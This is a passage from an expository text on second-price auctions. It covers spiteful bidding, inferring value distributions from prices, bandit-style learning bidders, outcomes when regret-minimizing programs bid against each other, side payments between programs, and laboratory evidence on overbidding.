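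When everyone paces, each bidder's pacing factor affects the prices others face, so the factors must form an equilibrium. Kroll and colleagues' guarantee of half the best possible liquid welfare applies to equilibria in which nobody overbids on average. Pacing is compatible with this condition because it lowers bids.

### A bidder that wants its rivals to pay more

In the dominance proof, all losing bids are equally good because they all earn zero. But the highest losing bid sets the price, and a bidder may want its rival to pay more, a motive economists call spite. A company might want a competitor to have less money for the next auction, or a person might resent somebody else's bargain.

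In the first example, B values the item at 7. If B knows that A will bid 10, it can bid 9.90 and raise A's payment from 7 to 9.90 at no cost to itself. But if B bids 9.90 and A bids 8, B wins and pays 8 for something worth 7 to it. The best spiteful bid is just below the rival's bid, if the rival's bid is above the bidder's own value, so B again has to guess what A will do.

Suppose that there are two bidders with independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and that one of them dislikes each unit of its rival's gain half as much as it likes a unit of its own. The rival bids truthfully. If the spiteful bidder raises its bid b slightly, the rival pays more whenever it still wins, which happens with probability 1 − b. But the spiteful bidder may also win at a price of about b, which is above its value v. The two effects balance when

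b − v = (1 − b)/2.

With a value of 0.4, the spiteful bidder should bid 0.6. If both bidders are equally spiteful, the symmetric equilibrium bid is v + (1 − v)/4, which is 0.55 for the same value. The best bid depends on the rival's motives, so no bid is dominant. Bidders with low values, who are the most likely to lose and so set the price, overbid the most. In this equilibrium, the item still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the average price rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

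Someone who sees only the bids can mistake spite for error. One way to distinguish them is to vary what bidders know about each other, since a spiteful bidder who knows a rival's value can raise the price with less risk of winning. Andreoni, Che and Kim (2006) ran such an experiment and found strong support for the theory's predictions about how this information affects bids. They also used the second-price auctions to examine the role of spite.

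## What can a bidder learn from the outcome and the price?

Suppose that A, B and C bid 10, 7 and 4, and the auctioneer publishes the price of 7. A learns that the highest rival bid was 7, but not who made it. B recognises its own bid, so it knows that it came second and that the winner bid at least 7. C learns that two bids were at least 7. Only A and the auctioneer know that A bid 10, so B and C cannot tell whether A gained 3 or nothing.

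If only the winner sees the price, A learns just as much as before. A loser learns only that somebody else bid at least as much as it did, so B cannot tell whether it came second or third.

Publishing the price helps C more than B. Suppose all three bid truthfully and know that their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 10. Without seeing the price, C would expect the winning bid to average 7.4, and seeing it raises this estimate to 8.5. B's estimate barely changes, from 8.6 to 8.5, because B already had an 82 percent chance of being the second-highest bidder.

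These inferences are about bids, and they apply to values only if people bid truthfully. In the equilibrium where A bids 10 and the others bid 0, the price of 0 gives no information about what the item is worth to B and C.

### Uses for the information

A bidder that knows its private value doesn't need any of this information to bid well in a single auction. An estimate of m helps only with other decisions, such as whether to pay to find out one's value, how far to scale down bids under a budget, or how much to bid today when a similar item is for sale tomorrow.

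A bidder that collects data for these purposes learns the exact value of m when it wins, but only that m was higher than its bid when it loses. If it bids 5 in 100 rounds and wins 60, it has 60 exact values of m, but it cannot tell whether m was just above 5 or far above it in the other 40. Published prices do not supply the missing values, because when the bidder loses, m is the winner's bid and the price is only the second-highest bid.

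Sellers can use the data to choose a reserve price. Foster and Ødegaard (2026), in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, start from the standard formula for the reserve price r that earns the seller most,

r = v₀ + (1 − F(r))/f(r).

Here v₀ is what the item is worth to the seller, F(r) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most r, and f is the corresponding density. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the item is worth nothing to the seller, the formula gives the reserve price of one half from the earlier example. The formula does not depend on the number of bidders, but the seller has to know F, and past auctions are the obvious place to look for it.

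### What prices alone reveal

An observer who sees nothing but prices can recover F under certain conditions. Suppose n bidders have independent values with distribution F and bid truthfully. The price is at most x in two cases. Either all n values are at most x, which has probability F^n, or exactly one value is above x, which has probability nF^(n−1)(1 − F). Adding these gives the distribution of prices,

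nF^(n−1) − (n − 1)F^n.

This expression always rises with F, so each price distribution corresponds to exactly one F. With two bidders it is 2F − F², which equals 3/4 at the median value, where F is 1/2. The median value is therefore the 75th percentile of prices, and an observer can find it from the prices alone. An observer can find other percentiles of the value distribution the same way.

| Number of bidders | Where the median value lies among prices |
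|---|---|
| 2 | 75th percentile |
| 3 | 50th percentile |
| 5 | 19th percentile |
| 10 | 1st percentile |

With ten bidders, only about 11 prices in 1,000 are below the median value, so prices provide a lot of information about high values and very little about low ones. This helps a seller choosing a reserve price in the upper range, but not somebody who wants to know what a typical person would pay.

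*Identification of Standard Auction Models* (Athey and Haile, 2002) shows that when bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution, prices are enough to recover that distribution. *Identification of Auction Models Using Order Statistics* (Luo and Xiao, 2022) notes that the observer must also know the number of bidders. An observer who assumes two bidders when there are three will mistake the 75th percentile of prices for the median value, when it is about the 67th percentile of values.

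Independence matters even more. Suppose there are two bidders and prices are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the bidders' values are independent, the median value is 0.75. But if both bidders always have the same value, the price equals that value, and the median is 0.5. The distribution of prices is the same in both cases, so no amount of price data can distinguish them.

A seller who wrongly assumes that the bidders' values are independent can lose a lot of revenue. If the item is worth nothing to the seller and the values are independent, the best reserve price is 2/3, which raises average revenue from 0.50 to 0.60. If the two values are always equal, the same reserve price reduces average revenue from 0.50 to 0.28, because it prevents two thirds of the sales and never raises the price in the rest.

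Unrecorded differences between items can also mislead an observer. Suppose half the cars in a set of auctions have a dent that bidders can see but the records omit. Prices vary because of the dents, and an observer who ignores this will conclude that bidders disagree more about a given car than they do. Luo and Xiao show how to separate the two sources of variation when items fall into a limited number of hidden types. The observer needs three neighbouring bids from each auction, such as the second-, third- and fourth-highest, or two such bids and a suitable additional variable.

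Bidders may also differ, so that A's values come from one distribution and B's from another. Prices alone are then not enough to identify each bidder's distribution, but prices together with the winners' identities are, if values are independent. *Estimation of Standard Auction Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) works out how much data this takes. To estimate every bidder's distribution over its whole range, its method needs a number of auctions that grows exponentially with the number of bidders. Low values are again the difficulty, because with ten bidders and uniform values, the price falls below a tenth of the maximum possible value only about once in 110 million auctions.

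Cherapanamjeri and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by estimating only the range of values likely to affect the outcome, and by letting the researcher insert bids or set a reserve price. Inserting a bid can reveal the highest of the other bids, which an ordinary price conceals, because a researcher who outbids everybody pays that amount. Inserting bids also costs money and changes the sale being studied.

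### When nobody knows how many bidders there were

In online auctions, the number of bidders is often unclear. The used cars in Foster and Ødegaard's data attracted about a dozen bidders each on average, but more than 700 people were watching. Some of the watchers would presumably have bid if the price had stayed low.

With the third-highest bid, one no longer needs to know the number of bidders. Given the third-highest value, the top two are independent draws from the values above it, however many bidders there were. The second-highest value exceeds x only if both draws do, so the probability of this is the square of the share of those values that exceed x. Suppose the second-highest bid exceeds $12,000 in a quarter of auctions where the third-highest is $10,000. Then half of all values above $10,000 are also above $12,000. Foster and Ødegaard extend this method, which they credit to Song,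 to longer runs of bids.

The method reveals only the shape of F above the third-highest bid, not the share of people with values below it. The seller does not need that share to calculate the reserve price, because it changes both 1 − F and f by the same factor, which cancels in the formula's ratio (1 − F)/f.

Each used car is different, so Foster and Ødegaard trained a language model to predict the distribution of values from the text of a listing. They trained it on half of about 65,800 auctions from 2014 to 2023 and used the other half to estimate the distribution. These were ascending auctions, in which the most the winner would have paid stays hidden, so they discarded the highest bid and treated the next-highest bids as truthful.

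They calculate that their reserve prices would have increased sales revenue by $165.8 million, or 14.6 percent. Lower reserve prices on some cars would have added $266.7 million in sales, and higher ones on others would have lost $101.0 million. These figures come from applying new reserve prices to old bids, not from a trial. The figures also measure revenue, not profit, so they don't account for the value of the cars that owners would give up in the added sales or keep in the lost ones.

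The method in *Inference in Auctions with Many Bidders Using Transaction Prices* (2023) needs only prices but assumes many bidders. With many bidders, the price distribution has a known form apart from a few constants. Rescaling the sorted prices removes the constants that depend on the number of bidders, and the remaining constant describes how quickly very high values become rare.

Auction sites that display the current second-highest bid provide more data than the final price alone. An earlier study by George and Hui used only final prices to estimate what buyers would pay for a piece of jewellery, while *A semi-parametric approach for estimating consumer valuation distributions using second price auctions* (2023) uses the whole sequence of displayed prices. This sequence needs careful interpretation because it depends on the order in which bidders arrive. If C and B bid before A, the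 displayed price rises to 4 and then to 7. If A and B bid first, it rises directly to 7, and C never has a chance to bid 4.

### Learning an item's worth by winning it

So far the bidders have known their own values, but an advertiser often doesn't know what showing an advert to a certain kind of user is worth until it has tried. Weed, Perchet and Rigollet study such a bidder in T second-price auctions for similar items. Each item's value to the bidder lies between 0 and 1 and varies at random around an unknown average v. It might be 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The bidder observes the value only when it wins.

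If the bidder knew v, it should bid v every time. If it instead bids the average of the values seen so far, it can stop winning permanently. Suppose users click 30 percent of the time and m is uniform between 0 and 1. With probability 70 percent, the first advert gets no click. The average is then 0, so the bidder bids 0, never wins again, and never sees another value that could correct the average. It forgoes an average gain of 0.045 in every later round. *Efficient Algorithms for Stochastic Repeated Second-price Auctions* (Achddou, Cappé and Garivier, 2020) reports simulations with these numbers in which the regret of bidding the plain average grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

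An estimate that is too high corrects itself, because the bidder keeps winning and seeing values. An estimate that is too low may never be corrected. The rule that Weed and colleagues propose, UCBID, therefore errs on the high side. The bidder bids 1 in the first round, which secures one observation. In round t, after w wins, it bids the average observed value plus

√(3 log t / (2w)),

or 1 if that is lower. The logarithm is the natural one. The table shows the bids of a bidder that has won half its auctions, with an average observed value of 0.4.

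| Round t | Wins w | Amount added | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The added amount shrinks as the bidder wins more rounds. It grows slowly while the bidder keeps losing, so the bidder eventually tries again. If the bidder still had only 100 wins by round 2,000, it would bid 0.74.

Overbidding lowers the bidder's current earnings but gives it more information. If v is really 0.4 and m is uniform, bidding 0.68 in round 200 lowers expected earnings in that round by about 0.04, half of what a truthful bidder would earn. But the bidder wins more often, so it collects more observations and can bid closer to v later.

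### How fast the regret grows

Weed and colleagues choose the added amount so that the probability of bidding below v in round t is at most 1/t². Underbidding then adds less than 2 to the total regret, however many rounds there are. Nearly all the regret comes from overbidding, and how large that regret is depends on how often rival bids fall just above v.

| Rival bids | Regret grows no faster than |
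|---|---|
| Any sequence | √(T log T) |
| None within Δ above v | (log T)/Δ |
| Random, spread smoothly around v | (log T)² |
| Random, bunched just above v (α < 1) | T^((1−α)/2) × (log T)^((1+α)/2) |

The exponent α, introduced earlier, is smaller when rival bids bunch more tightly just above v. Over a million rounds, regret is guaranteed to be at most about 18,200, or 0.018 per round, for arbitrary rival bids. If no rival bid falls within 0.1 above v, the bound falls to about 1,660. The bidder doesn't have to know which case applies, because the rule is the same in all of them. Weed and colleagues also prove that no other rule can do much better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

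All these guarantees require m to be independent of the current item's value, given what happened in earlier rounds. This condition fails if rivals can tell which items are worth more to the bidder and bid higher on them. The bidder would then win mostly the bad items, as in the winner's curse. The condition does allow rivals to learn from past rounds, but a guarantee about one bidder's earnings does not establish what happens when several learning programs bid against each other.

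Achddou and colleagues found a gap in the proof that matters for items of low value. The bidder learns only when it wins, and even with the right bid it wins only some of the time. When rival bids are spread smoothly, the bound on regret must therefore include a factor of one divided by the probability of winning with a bid of v. If v is 0.01 and m is uniform, a bidder who bids correctly gets one observation per hundred rounds on average, so the factor is 100. Many adverts have low values like this because clicks are rare.

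klUCBID, an improved version of UCBID, overbids less when clicks are rare. UCBID adds the same amount to the average click rate whether that average is 0.01 or 0.5. But if only 10 of 1,000 adverts got a click, the true rate is very unlikely to be near 0.1. After 1,000 wins in 10,000 rounds with that average, UCBID bids about 0.13, while klUCBID with a comparable setting bids about 0.05. If rival bids are spread fairly evenly, the guarantee for the least favourable v improves from √T log T to (log T)².

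For advertisers whose bidding platforms allow only simple instructions, Achddou and colleagues also analyse a two-phase rule. The bidder bids the maximum until it has a reasonable estimate, then either gives up or bids the plain average. The rule works well for valuable items, because a bidder with enough early observations is unlikely to get stuck at zero. For low-value items, the bidder spends too much at the start, and the rule's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(1/3).

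### If losers see the winning bid

The item's value may also change over time without a pattern. Averaging past values then doesn't help, so bidders have to compare how different bids would have done. For this, Weed and colleagues assume that a losing bidder sees m, the winner's bid. Publishing the price, as in the first example, is not enough, because B would have to learn A's bid of 10, which Vickrey thought an auctioneer might prefer to keep secret.

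Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value*, generalise this kind of feedback to other auctions. In their model of outcome-based feedback, the bidder finds out after each round what every possible bid would have won and what it would have cost, but learns the item's value only after winning. In a second-price auction, this means the bidder sees m after every round and the value after a win.

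The bidder chooses at random from a list of possible bids, with probabilities that depend on past results. A standard learning method, EXP3, updates only the bid that the bidder made. Feng and colleagues' method, WIN-EXP, updates many bids at once. For example, if the bidder wins an item worth 0.8 at a price of 0.5, every bid above 0.5 would have earned the same 0.3. If it loses to a bid of 0.5, every bid below 0.5 would also have lost. The method gives more weight to results that were unlikely under the current probabilities, to avoid bias against bids it rarely tests.

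When a bidder chooses among K bids, regret relative to the best fixed bid is at most 4√(T log K), while standard methods guarantee only regret proportional to √(TK). Increasing K from 100 to 10,000 raises the first bound by about 40 percent and multiplies the second by ten. A bidder who can see the rival bids therefore loses surprisingly little by not knowing their own value. However, even the best fixed bid may do poorly if the value changes a lot.

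Feng and colleagues tested WIN-EXP in simulated search-advertising auctions with 20 bidders and three positions. It had lower regret than EXP3, even when they added errors to the reported click rates. It also did better when the bidder saw only the results of its own bids and had to estimate the rest. Search engines offer advertisers tools that estimate how many clicks other bids would have brought, so the assumption about feedback is plausible in that market.

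### When winning changes later values

An advert is usually worth less to the advertiser if the same user has just seen it. *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values and Aggregated Feedback* (Heymann and Sakhi, 2026) studies a bidder whose value for an item depends on the time since its last win. The value drops after each win and then gradually recovers.

Bidding the current value is no longer best, because a win also reduces what the bidder can expect to earn later. Suppose an advert is worth 0.5 now, and showing it would lower expected later earnings by 0.2. The bidder breaks even at a price of 0.3, so it should bid 0.3. But the loss of 0.2 depends on how cheaply the bidder could win later auctions. The bidder therefore has to learn its own values and also the distribution of m, which a bidder with a fixed value doesn't need to know.

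Feedback is also scarcer than in the earlier models. The auctions come in episodes, such as all the chances to show adverts to one user, and the bidder learns only the total result of each episode. It can work out the value of each win by comparing episodes. If two wins, each 2 hours after the previous one, were worth 0.6 in total, then a win after 2 hours is worth about 0.3. If another episode had one win after 2 hours and one after 5, and the total was 0.9, then a win after 5 hours is worth about 0.6. Because results vary randomly, the bidder needs many episodes and estimates the values by linear regression.

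To estimate the distribution of m, the bidder uses the record described above, which has exact prices for wins but only lower limits for losses. Heymann and Sakhi prove that this record is enough, because the best policy depends only on how rival bids are distributed up to the highest bid that policy would make. The bidder therefore doesn't need to know how narrowly it lost an auction. Bidding the current value for a while isn't the best policy, but those bids are high enough to collect the data.

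Their best method again bids on the high side, because it overestimates the item's value and underestimates the chance of winning. Over N episodes, its regret grows roughly like log N if the values and the distribution of m follow straight lines between known points, and roughly like N^(1/3) if they are only smooth. Regret here is measured against the best possible policy, a more demanding standard than the best fixed bid. A simpler method, which bids high for about √N episodes and then follows the policy estimated from the data, has regret of order √N in the straight-line case.

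These results assume that rival bids come from the same distribution throughout, regardless of what the bidder does. Heymann and Sakhi consider this reasonable for a bidder with a small share of a large market. They tested the methods in one simulated environment, and the results broadly matched the theory.

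## What happens when learning programs bid for their users?

In many online markets, the rivals are programs that change their bids as they learn, too. An advertiser typically tells a program what a click is worth, and the program bids in thousands of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that two such programs may never reach truthful bidding under the second-price rule, and that a user can gain by telling the program a false value.

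### How the programs choose their bids

Suppose an item is worth 1 to user A and 0.5 to user B in every round. Each user reports a value to their own program, which can bid any multiple of a small step, say 0.01, from zero up to that value.

The programs use a standard learning method called multiplicative weights. Each possible bid has a weight, and the program picks a bid at random with a probability proportional to its weight. All the weights are equal at first. After each round, the program works out what every bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid. It then multiplies each bid's weight by

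1 + η × (what the bid would have earned),

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If η is 0.1 and A's program bids 0.30, any bid from 0.31 to 0.50 would have earned B's program 0.20, so the weights of these bids rise by 2 percent. The weights of bids below 0.30 stay the same. The method requires each program to see the rival's bid after every round, even when it loses.

### Why the price stays low

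In simulations of 50,000 auctions, A's program won almost every time but paid only about 0.27 on average, although the item was worth 0.5 to B. The average price was between 0.256 and 0.271 for all four learning methods that Kolumbus and Nisan tried.

At first, both programs bid roughly at random. Whenever B's program bids 0.50, A's program would earn 0.50 from any higher bid and nothing from any lower one, so its weights shift towards bids above 0.50, and it soon makes such bids nearly every time. From then on, every bid B's program can make earns zero, so its weights stop changing and don't shift towards B's value. B's program keeps picking bids from the whole range between 0 and 0.50. If it picked them all equally often, the average price would be 0.25. The actual average is slightly higher because B's program won a few early rounds, mostly with high bids, which raised those bids' weights.

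A's program does equally well bidding 0.51 or 0.99, because both bids win at the same price. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when the two users' values differ, the winning program's bids eventually spread evenly between those values. The losing program continues to place every bid from zero to its user's value with positive probability.

Neither program has much regret, since no fixed bid would have earned B's program more. The programs have settled into a mixture of the low-revenue equilibria described earlier, where the loser can bid below its value without reducing its payoff. Welfare is still at its maximum, but the auctioneer loses nearly half its revenue. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller loss in real advertising markets, which have many bidders and values that vary between auctions.

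The outcome also depends on how fast each program learns. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) show that B's program does learn to bid truthfully if its learning rate is far higher than A's. The weight of B's truthful bid, relative to another bid, is roughly e^(ηG), where η is B's learning rate and G is how much more the truthful bid would have earned so far. G stops growing once A's program always bids above 0.50, which takes a number of rounds proportional to one divided by A's learning rate, so the exponent depends on the ratio of B's learning rate to A's. If the rates are equal, the exponent levels off and B's program keeps making lower bids. But B has little reason to choose a faster program, because B loses the auctions either way.

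### Why a user might report the wrong value

Now suppose B's opponent is C, who values the item at 0.4. If both report their true values, C's program almost always loses. If C reports 1 instead, C's program behaves just as A's did and wins nearly every auction, even though B values the item more. The average price is about 0.27, so C earns about 0.13 per round.

In a single auction against a truthful bid of 0.5, the same exaggeration would cost C 0.1. C gains from it here because C's report affects what B's program learns. The proof that truthful bidding is dominant holds the highest rival bid, m, fixed, which is still valid within each round. In any one round, C would even do slightly better by bidding 0.4, because it would then never pay more than 0.4. But if C's program did this regularly, B's program would win some rounds with bids above 0.4 and learn to bid higher.

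*Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a study of how applications share data-centre networks, proves that truthful bidding is weakly dominant in repeated second-price auctions if a bid does not affect later prices. That condition fails when a rival bidder is a program that learns from each bid.

Kolumbus and Nisan treat the users' choice of reports as a separate game. The user with the higher report gains by exaggerating further. If C reports 10, nearly all of C's early bids are above 0.5, so B's program learns almost nothing and the price averages about 0.25, half of B's report. C gains from winning as long as B reports less than about 0.8, twice C's value.

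B almost always loses, so any report well below C's is equally good for B. To win, B would have to report more than 10 and pay about 5. If C reports 10 and B reports 0.5, neither can gain by changing their report, so the reports form an equilibrium with a welfare of 0.4 instead of 0.5. B could equally well report 0.1 or 0.7, which would make the price about 0.05 or 0.35. Because there are so many equilibria, Kolumbus and Nisan could not predict the auctioneer's revenue.

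### What changes under the first-price rule

In simulated first-price auctions with values of 1 and 0.5, A's program again won nearly every time, but it paid about 0.5. The winner pays its own bid, so if A's program wins with a bid of 0.80, it learns that it could have won for less by bidding lower. Once it bids below 0.50, B's program can profit by outbidding it, so B's program learns to bid more. The price therefore settles near 0.50. C no longer gains by reporting 1, because winning against B costs about 0.5.

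Low regret alone is not enough to produce this outcome. Suppose both users value the item at 1 and their programs always bid the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73. With ties broken at random, each program earns 0.271 on average. No fixed bid would earn more than about 0.27, so neither program has any regret, yet the average price is only 0.46. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan prove in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (2016) that first-price revenue can be as low as 26 percent of the second-highest value when no bidder has regret.

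Kolumbus and Nisan therefore assume that the programs are "mean-based", as multiplicative weights is, meaning that they rarely make a bid that has clearly done worse on average than another. They prove that if the long-run distribution of two such programs' bids converges, the user with the higher value almost always wins and pays close to the second-highest value. They conjecture that this result holds for multiplicative weights even without assuming convergence.

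Later work has only partly removed this condition. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to reserve prices and other kinds of bidders, but still assumes bids settle down. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that mean-based programs converge to a Nash equilibrium if at least two bidders share the highest value.

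The advantage of the first-price rule also disappears when the auctioneer sells two advertising positions, one of which gets half as many clicks. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two users who both value a click at 1 and pay their own bids. In equilibrium, one reports the highest possible value and the other reports about 0.54. The auctioneer then gets 11 percent of the welfare, compared with 31 percent if both report truthfully. These figures rely on a pattern of bids that Kolumbus and Nisan observed in simulations but could not derive.

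### Why random bidding helps

In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) had reached a more favorable conclusion about second-price auctions. They proved that mean-based programs learn to bid truthfully with high probability if they all begin with a long phase of uniformly random bidding.

During this phase, the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so B's program gets evidence against every wrong bid. On average, a bid of 0.50 earns 0.005 more per round than a bid of 0.40. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, A's program stops bidding below 0.50 before this small advantage adds up.

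The random phase may have to be very long. With a learning rate of 0.001, a common choice for a million rounds, B's program would need about 600,000 random rounds before it became 20 times as likely to bid 0.50 as 0.40. The required number grows more slowly than the total number of rounds, so the phase takes up a smaller share of a longer series.

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues also assume that each bidder draws a new value in every round, so the highest rival bid keeps varying after the random phase. B's program therefore still wins sometimes and still gets evidence that underbidding lowers its payoff. Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the different results to the random phase, while Aggarwal and colleagues attribute them to the new values. Either can provide that evidence. With fixed values, a multiplicative-weights program that learned to bid truthfully in the random phase would keep doing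 so, because its weights don't change while it loses. But the theorem does not cover that case, and other mean-based programs might not keep bidding truthfully.

The auctioneer can also supply the randomness by picking one bidder at random in a small fraction of rounds, drawing a random price, and selling to that bidder if their bid is at least the price. Truthful bidding is then strictly better than any other bid, even for a bidder who would never win the ordinary auction. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based programs learn to bid truthfully when the auctioneer mixes a rule of this kind into a second-price auction. A user can then gain only a vanishing amount by misreporting.

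Random sales reduce the auctioneer's revenue because the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. If the auctioneer uses the same mixture in all T rounds, its total loss compared with truthful second-price bidding grows roughly like T^(3/4). If it uses the random rule first and then switches to the ordinary auction, the loss grows like √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these losses are about 32,000 and 1,000.

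### Do reinforcement learners behave differently?

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates what each bid will earn now and later. The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In the simplest version, the program updates only the estimate for the bid it made.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran 1,000 simulations, each with a million auctions between two Q-learning programs that both valued the item at 1. In second-price auctions the programs learned to bid close to 1, while in first-price auctions their bids averaged 0.24. These results seem to be the opposite of what Kolumbus and Nisan found for both formats.

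The second-price results do not conflict, because Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem applies only when the two users' values differ. If A's program always bids above B's value, it can stop B's program from learning. It cannot bid that high if the values are equal and neither program overbids.

The first-price results do conflict, because the learning methods differ. Suppose both Q-learning programs bid 0.20 and one then tries 0.40. In a first-price auction, it learns to lower its bid to just above 0.20, where the two programs can easily settle on a low bid again. In a second-price auction, it pays 0.20 for any bid above 0.20, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the programs the lowest bid that would have won and had them update their estimates for all bids, first-price bidding became competitive too. Google has given bidders this information since it moved its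 display-advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that the low revenue in first-price auctions came from specific implementations of Q-learning with identical bidders. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report similar results for language models in first-price auctions in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

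Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues trained more sophisticated Q-learning programs, which used a neural network to choose a bid based on the bidder's current value. These programs also learned to bid truthfully in second-price auctions where values changed.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, help explain when learning programs keep prices away from the competitive level. They study programs that learn to avoid an action if some other action has done strictly better in almost every past round. Such programs eventually stop using any action that is strictly dominated, and any that becomes strictly dominated once others are ruled out. In the paper's pricing game, this leads to competitive prices. Q-learning programs can avoid this outcome because they may accept a lower payoff now for a higher one later.

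The theorem covers multiplicative weights, but it gives a second-price auctioneer little protection. Truthful bidding is only weakly dominant, and in the rounds B's program loses, bidding 0.10 does no worse than bidding 0.50. The program can therefore avoid every strictly dominated bid and still leave the price at 0.27.

The gap between the top two values also matters when programs use auctions to divide up a task. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), the price an agent pays for the current state of a task is the reward for the agent that produced it. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant if agents care only about the current transaction. But the price reflects the full value of the earlier work only if the highest bidder competes against an exact copy of itself. Without a copy, the price is at most the second-highest value when bids are truthful, and Kolumbus and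 Nisan's result suggests that learning programs might pay even less.

### Programs that pay each other

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) assume that users can instruct their programs to make payments to other programs that depend on everyone's bids. They prove that the auctioneer in a second-price auction may then receive nothing.

If A values the item at 1 and B values it at 0.5, A can instruct its program to pay B's program 0.01 whenever A's program bids 1 and B's program bids zero. A also commits its program to paying B's program a huge sum if A's program ever bids anything other than 1, so A's program learns to always bid 1. B's program cannot win at a profit against this bid, so it earns most by bidding zero and collecting the 0.01. The auction price is then zero, and A gains 0.99 per round after paying B's program.

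B cannot profit by paying A's program to bid less, because B would have to compensate it for the huge penalty. A could gain at most another 0.01 by changing the instructions. The arrangement is therefore very close to an equilibrium, and A can make the payment as small as A likes. Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that it is never an equilibrium for all users to make no payments, whatever low-regret programs they choose.

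When users A and B bid through mean-based programs in first-price auctions and B's program makes no payments, A does best by paying B's program 0.25 each time that program bids zero. This sets a minimum for what the two users earn in any equilibrium with payments.

| Auction, with values of 1 and 0.5 | A earns | B earns | Auctioneer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, truthful bids | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
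| Second-price, multiplicative weights | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Second-price, with payments of 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First-price, multiplicative weights | about 0.50 | about 0 | about 0.50 |
| First-price, with payments | at least 0.56 | at least 0.25 | at most 0.19 |

Random bidding at the start would not protect the auctioneer from such payments, because they make a bid of zero the best response for B's program. Without the payments, the program underbids because it lacks evidence. The model assumes that users know each other's values and leave their payment instructions unchanged long enough for the programs to learn. Whether real bidding programs could make such payments depends on the platform and the law.

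### Learning across many auctions at once

Suppose a user wants one of ten items, each on sale in a separate second-price auction. With 101 possible bids for each item, there are more than 10²⁰ combinations of bids, and multiplicative weights would need a weight for each combination.

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, prove that no better method can fully avoid this problem. No efficient algorithm can learn with low regret unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which nobody has shown. The result holds even if the user values all the items equally, wants only one of them, and faces rival bids drawn from a fixed distribution.

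Bidding on more items raises the chance that the user wins at least one, but also the chance that the user pays for several. The best combination depends on which items tend to be cheap at the same time. Even with a complete list of past prices, finding a nearly optimal combination is computationally hard. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis show that a program that learned efficiently with low regret could also solve this problem.

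Researchers have extended the welfare guarantees for equilibria of simultaneous auctions to bidders with low regret. But bidders with limited computing power may be unable to achieve low regret, which weakens the case for relying on these auctions.

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis therefore propose an easier standard, which they call no-envy learning. It compares the user's earnings with what the user would have earned by buying the best fixed set of items in every round at the prices the rivals set. They give an efficient method for meeting this standard for a broad class of values, if the program can quickly find the user's favorite set at any given prices. Welfare remains within a constant factor of the maximum. But a user whose program meets the standard might still have earned more with a fixed combination of moderate bids, which would have won items only when they were cheap.

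## Do people and language models bid truthfully?

Most people don't bid truthfully in second-price sealed-bid auctions. In laboratory experiments, they usually bid more than their value, and practice does little to correct this. Older language models don't bid truthfully either, but most of them bid too little. Both people and older models bid much closer to their values in an ascending clock auction.

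### How people bid in the laboratory

Researchers can't observe what a stamp is worth to a collector, so in laboratory auctions they assign each participant a value, which tells them what a truthful bid would be. A participant with an assigned value of $10 who wins at a price of $7 earns $3 in cash.

Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) used this method to compare the sealed-bid and ascending formats, which should produce the same prices. Prices were higher in the sealed-bid auctions because participants kept bidding above their values. In the ascending auctions, they overbid for a few rounds and then settled on the dominant strategy.

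Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, tested how bids respond to the pricing rule. Students bid in groups of five or ten, with values spread evenly between $0 and $28.30. After each round, everyone saw every bid and that bidder's value. The table shows the bids in groups of five, counting a bid within five cents of the value as equal to it.

| The winner pays | Bids below value | Bids equal to value | Bids above value |
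|---|---|---|---|
| Its own bid | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| The second-highest bid | 6% | 27% | 67% |
| The third-highest bid | 4% | 6% | 90% |

In equilibrium, five risk-neutral bidders would bid four fifths of their value in the first-price auction, exactly their value in the second-price auction, and four thirds of their value in the third-price auction. So the students adjusted to each rule in the right direction. But most of them missed the right bid in the second-price auction, the only one of the three in which the right bid doesn't depend on the rivals. Their overbids averaged a little over $1 and were roughly the same size whatever their value.

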